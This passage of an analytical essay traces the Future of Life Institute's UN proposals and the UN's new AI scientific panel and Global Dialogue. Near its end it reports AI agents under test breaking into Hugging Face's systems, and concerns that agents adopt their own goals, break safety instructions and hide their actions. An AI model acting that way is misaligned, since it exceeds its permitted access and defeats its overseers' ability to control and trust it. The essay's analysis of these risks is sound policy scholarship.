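A survey for the body may have encouraged this choice. In May 2024 the envoy's office asked 348 experts from 68 countries how worried they were that various harms would become substantially worse over the next 18 months. Damage to the reliability of public information ranked highest, with 78 per cent concerned or very concerned. Fewer than half were that worried about AI systems acting in unintended ways, a category that included loss of human control. But the 18-month limit meant the question didn't measure the longer-term fears that led people to found organisations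 like FLI. Experts from outside the Western group were also more concerned about unintended autonomous actions than Western experts, averaging 3.28 against 2.95 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the results don't support the idea that loss of control is mainly a Western worry.

### Do the matches show influence?

The UN AI Advisory Body did not credit FLI with anything. FLI is not among the donors it thanked, who were mostly governments, and the only visible connection is Tallinn's name in the list of members. An organisation could still have changed the body's mind without being credited, because the body identified respondents only by type, such as companies or academics, when it summarised comments on its interim report.

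Some of the shared ideas had earlier sources. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a forum, it cited the UN's own 2020 plan for an advisory body, so it was partly asking the UN to carry out an existing proposal. For the scientific panel, the High-level Advisory Body named four precedents, including the IPCC, the UN's committee on atomic radiation and its science body on biodiversity. It also pointed to a scientific report on advanced AI that the British government had commissioned. The title *Governing AI for Humanity* also has a likely source inside the UN. In his policy brief for the Compact, Guterres listed governing AI "for humanity" among the areas that urgently needed cooperation.

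Other organisations also sent the UN ideas about AI. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank in Geneva, held three workshops and reviewed the submissions the Compact had received by the end of January 2023, before the Future of Life Institute (FLI) sent its own. It found many of them strong and tried to write one that would complement them. Because FLI ran the 25-organisation consultation, it isn't independent evidence, but it does show that other specialists also wanted a body like the IPCC and talks open to every country. The idea of an IAEA for AI did not originate with FLI either.

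Some later proposals drew on the advisory body's work. For example, the World Federalist Movement, which campaigns for stronger global institutions, built on the body's interim report when it asked the UN to set out a process for creating a global framework for AI governance.

The wording of the two documents does not suggest that FLI influenced the report either. FLI described its expert panel as an "informational clearinghouse", while the UN AI Advisory Body wanted the UN to be a "clearing house" for standards, which is a different role. Both documents warned of races to the bottom and information asymmetries, but these phrases are common in technology policy. The body used neither loyalty nor the Windfall Clause, the ideas that would have pointed most clearly to FLI because few other organisations were promoting them at the UN.

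This pattern suggests that FLI and the body drew on common sources, though some of the body's members may also have read FLI's paper. The final report needed majority support from a very mixed group, whose members were more likely to agree on a panel modelled on the IPCC than on an unfamiliar principle such as loyalty, whoever suggested it.

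## How were the proposals received, and what did the UN create?

In September 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) told the British government that its pause letter had led to hearings in the United States Senate, a formal reply from the European Parliament, and a call from UNESCO for a global ethical framework. It also mentioned its role as a UN champion for AI, but did not mention any response to the submission it had sent the UN six months earlier. FLI was advertising its influence, so it would probably have included a favourable reply from the UN or a government if it had received one.

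Some of the public response to the advisory body was hostile. Its critics were commenting on the body's plans and interim report, so their views are not judgments of FLI's paper, even where FLI and the body made similar proposals.

### Objections to the advisory body

Complaints began before the body had any members, when Global Partners Digital and 27 other civil society groups, including Access Now and ARTICLE 19, wrote to Gill about the public call for nominations. The groups argued that three weeks was too short to agree on joint candidates, which usually requires forming a committee and collecting and reviewing names, and that civil society candidates might be underrepresented as a result. They also objected that the UN would judge nominees on their "suitability" without defining the term. They asked for six more weeks, published criteria, a public list of nominations and guaranteed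 seats for civil society. The body's eventual members included campaigners.

Critics of the interim report disagreed most sharply about its brief mention of AI as an existential threat. AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation in Berlin and Zurich, traced this language to longtermism in *If you want to help humanity, don't fall for “AI” hype* (2024). Longtermism is the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. AlgorithmWatch claimed that technology companies and investors were funding the idea, and feared that talk of existential threats would distract from existing problems, such as discrimination and surveillance at work, and could even be used to excuse present harms for the sake of a greater good later.

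Saad and 16 co-signatories, from Oxford and New York University, complained by contrast that the body had mentioned the threat so briefly, and with so many qualifications, that readers might doubt whether to take it seriously. They wanted the body to adopt the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They also suggested that states rehearse AI emergencies and agree in advance how to respond if AI passed certain thresholds. One possible response was a coordinated pause in development, close to what FLI had demanded in its open letter.

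The advisory body's final report partly satisfied both sides by acknowledging fears of human extinction but concentrating on the near term. AlgorithmWatch's worry about distraction is less convincing when applied to institutions than to public debate, because an expert panel or an incident-reporting system can deal with both present and future harms.

AlgorithmWatch made a stronger case about the law. It called the interim report's list of functions "shockingly under-ambitious" because six of the seven involved only observation, voluntary standards or self-regulation. It accepted that a binding global treaty was not feasible while conflicts between states were growing, but it wanted the body to study existing binding laws, such as the EU's, and advise other countries on how to copy them. The final report does not recommend this. Its closest recommendation is the policy dialogue, where governments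 would compare their approaches.

AlgorithmWatch also accused the body of a false balance between AI's risks and its opportunities. It argued that many of the promised benefits were speculative and that efficiency gains cannot make up for violations of human rights. The Association for Progressive Communications (2024), a network of digital rights groups, by contrast applauded the interim report's balance. It was more worried that a new UN organ would add bureaucracy and use up scarce money when existing bodies might do the work. It also wanted developers to halt risky work beyond a set threshold, which went further than anything in FLI's UN submission.

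Apollo Research (2024), a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities such as deception, proposed a UN AI Observatory. Companies and regulators increasingly rely on such tests, but the methods are immature. A test may measure the wrong thing or give a different result when repeated. A system's risks can also change after release if the developer updates it or adds tools such as internet access. Apollo wanted the observatory to hold a yearly research conference, give national AI safety institutes a protected channel for sharing findings, and record accidents and near misses. The advisory body did not recommend an observatory, though it suggested that governments share information on serious incidents through the policy dialogue.

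### From the Compact to two new institutions

*Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*, by Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo, describes the Compact as the General Assembly's first attempt at a comprehensive agreement on digital governance. The last of the Compact's five objectives is to enhance the international governance of AI. Under that objective, member states promised to create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue, the first two items on the advisory body's list. They left the details to later negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica.

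The General Assembly set up both institutions in a single resolution on 26 August 2025. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the EU welcomed the consensus on the text. The United States forced a vote on a different resolution at the same meeting, but not on this one.

| | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
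| Who takes part | 40 unpaid experts, serving in a personal capacity | All member states, with companies, researchers and civil society |
| How long | Three years, to 11 February 2029 | Two meetings, in July 2026 and May 2027 |
| What it produces | A yearly report, plus briefs on particular subjects | Discussion and a summary by the co-chairs |
| Main limit | Makes no policy recommendations | Makes no binding rules |

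The UN was more open about choosing the panel than it had been about the advisory body. Its *Open Call for Candidates* listed the selection criteria: expertise, a mixture of disciplines, and a balance of regions and sexes. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer. Guterres then proposed 19 women and 21 men, as Lennon reported in *AI 'moving at the speed of light' warns Guterres*. The General Assembly had the final decision.

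By then the United States had turned against the project. In February 2026 it demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members, and the list passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

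The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". In her view, the UN should stick to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The objection to regulation doesn't apply well to the panel, which regulates nothing. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing his reported links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* also records Britain's request that the panel publish its rules for using evidence and handling disagreements.

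Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the panel the "direct product" of one of the advisory body's recommendations.

### The panel's first findings

The panel chose as its co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its appointment, and plans a full one in 2027. The preliminary report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. In a United Nations press release (2026), Bengio said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, on its own or in the hands of malicious users.

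At the United Nations launch briefing, Ressa illustrated the speed of progress with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be too hard for AI. The best score had risen from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. She also said that the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters. Every finding in the report needed the agreement of all 40 members, so she called it the "floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The members had written the report in about six weeks, using figures that ran only to May, which she admitted already felt like a while ago.

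Reporters repeatedly asked why the panel had not recommended anything. One asked why it had not called for an international body to examine new models before their release. Another pointed out that climate scientists had spent decades describing a problem that governments then failed to solve. Bengio answered that recommendations would make the panel's work political and damage its ability to provide evidence. He cited the IPCC, where politicians argue over the summaries of scientific reports. He said that policy was the Dialogue's job and that panel members could still campaign in their own time, as he and Ressa did.

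FLI had wanted its panel to issue recommendations, so the UN's panel is weaker than FLI's proposal on this point. Bengio's reasons are good for a panel whose members come from 37 countries. But the separation only works if governments use the evidence, and two people who helped run the Dialogue doubted that they would. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), Finlay and the Costa Rican minister Paula Bogantes Zamora complained that scientists and diplomats were working on separate tracks. They wanted a formal channel to carry the panel's findings into the Dialogue before its next meeting.

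The panel can respond faster than a yearly report suggests. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel published a brief on the incident on 21 September. Bengio said three conditions for losing control had come together outside a laboratory: a goal that conflicted with what people wanted, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports the panel's conclusion that the traditional way of safeguarding AI was "unravelling". The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty as a sign of safety.

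Some critics thought the panel was letting companies off too lightly. Salvaggio (2026) argued in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the preliminary report's definition of AI, adapted from OECD and EU definitions, leaves out the people who design and train it. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, made a similar complaint about the September brief. (Dignum had served on the advisory body.) They wrote that the panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected legal liability. They also found the panel itself opaque.

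The criticism about oversight is only partly fair. The panel acknowledged that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, and it pointed to incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation and medicine as models. But it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. Better company security would help contain such an agent but would not explain why it behaved that way. Liability and technical research therefore complement each other, and a panel that makes no recommendations is poorly placed to argue for liability.

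### The Geneva meeting

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended and 163 countries took part, according to the United Nations' *Global Cooperation on AI Governance*, though Finlay and Bogantes Zamora put the number of countries at 170. Of the UN's work, the Dialogue most resembles the open forum FLI had requested, although FLI also wanted its forum to discuss military AI. The General Assembly left military uses aside when it met about the Dialogue in September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Guterres nevertheless repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons in his Geneva speech.

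The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments ranked help with building skills and infrastructure first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. This difference matters for FLI's agenda because a forum where every state has a voice will spend much of its time on what most states want, and most states have no frontier AI companies to regulate.

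The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four headings under which the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, summarised the meeting: AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. These are broad enough for almost any government to accept. Participants also discussed safety, but it had no heading of its own.

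Despite its February vote, the United States did not boycott the Dialogue. It sent a White House adviser, who spoke about economic growth and AI adoption. It was also building its own coalition, and in June 34 other countries joined it in signing a statement on AI opportunities. China was promoting a new World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai, and 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish it. FLI had argued in 2023 that the UN's credibility made it the best host for international work on AI. By the summer of 2026, both leading AI powers were backing alternatives, and the Dialogue had a mandate for only one more meeting.

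Progress on funding was slower. The UN's overview of its AI work lists a July 2025 report on voluntary financing and a September 2026 report on developing countries' difficulties, but not the global fund that the advisory body had recommended.

### Pressure for stronger action

Some people wanted the UN to go much further. In March 2026, signatories of an open letter asked for a special General Assembly session on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026) lists the panel's co-chairs among the letter's recipients. In September, a candidate to succeed Guterres called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

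On 23 September, the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, told the Security Council that AI could escape human control, and they also asked for international rules. Amodei wanted governments to agree that AI must not help build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing them. Britain promised to pursue a single set of global safety standards when it led the G20, and France compared the moment to the start of the atomic age.

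The American science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any "new global governance structure". ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that China's ambassador warned against cliques in technology and urged countries to share open-source models. An agency with inspectors would need the cooperation of both countries, which together have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest clusters.

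### What FLI asked for later

Within months of its March 2023 submission to the UN, FLI was asking for more. In March it had wanted to see how an expert panel fared before countries began designing an international agency. In its September paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit, it asked the countries attending to start designing the agency immediately and to discuss a blueprint at the next summit, which it suggested holding in May 2024. The agency would identify risks, promote common limits on dangerous capabilities and help governments enforce them. Britain would provide a temporary secretariat, and FLI did not ask for the agency to belong to the UN.

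FLI also recommended licences for the largest training runs, independent audits before release, and a register of large concentrations of computing power. It asked Britain to keep autonomous weapons off the agenda because a treaty process was already emerging elsewhere. It repeated the March submission's call for more safety research funding, but not its proposals on loyalty and the Windfall Clause.

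FLI later began to campaign for a prohibition on superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio, the panel's co-chair, among the first signatories. He had therefore publicly endorsed an FLI policy, even though he kept policy out of the panel's reports.

The day after the Security Council meeting, FLI's president and chief executive responded to the week's speeches. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls for slower development and more cooperation but wrote that the situation required "practical solutions". He wanted every country to adopt four:

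- licences, which companies would need both before developing a system and before releasing it;
- liability for companies, and criminal liability for executives, when their systems cause significant harm;
- a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself;
- a ban from national markets for companies that fail basic safety requirements.

Governments could adopt all of these without the UN, which makes them faster than a treaty and less vulnerable to an American or Chinese veto. The ban from national markets would be a country's main way to put pressure on foreign companies. It would have more force in the EU than in a small country, because a developer would lose more sales by leaving. A government acting alone also cannot stop a company from training a dangerous system abroad, which is the problem the agency in FLI's 2023 paper was meant to address.

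FLI continued to work with the UN, and later that month it sponsored a forum in New York with partners including six governments, the UN's human rights office and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Ministers and UN officials at the forum urged states to use a November conference to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons.
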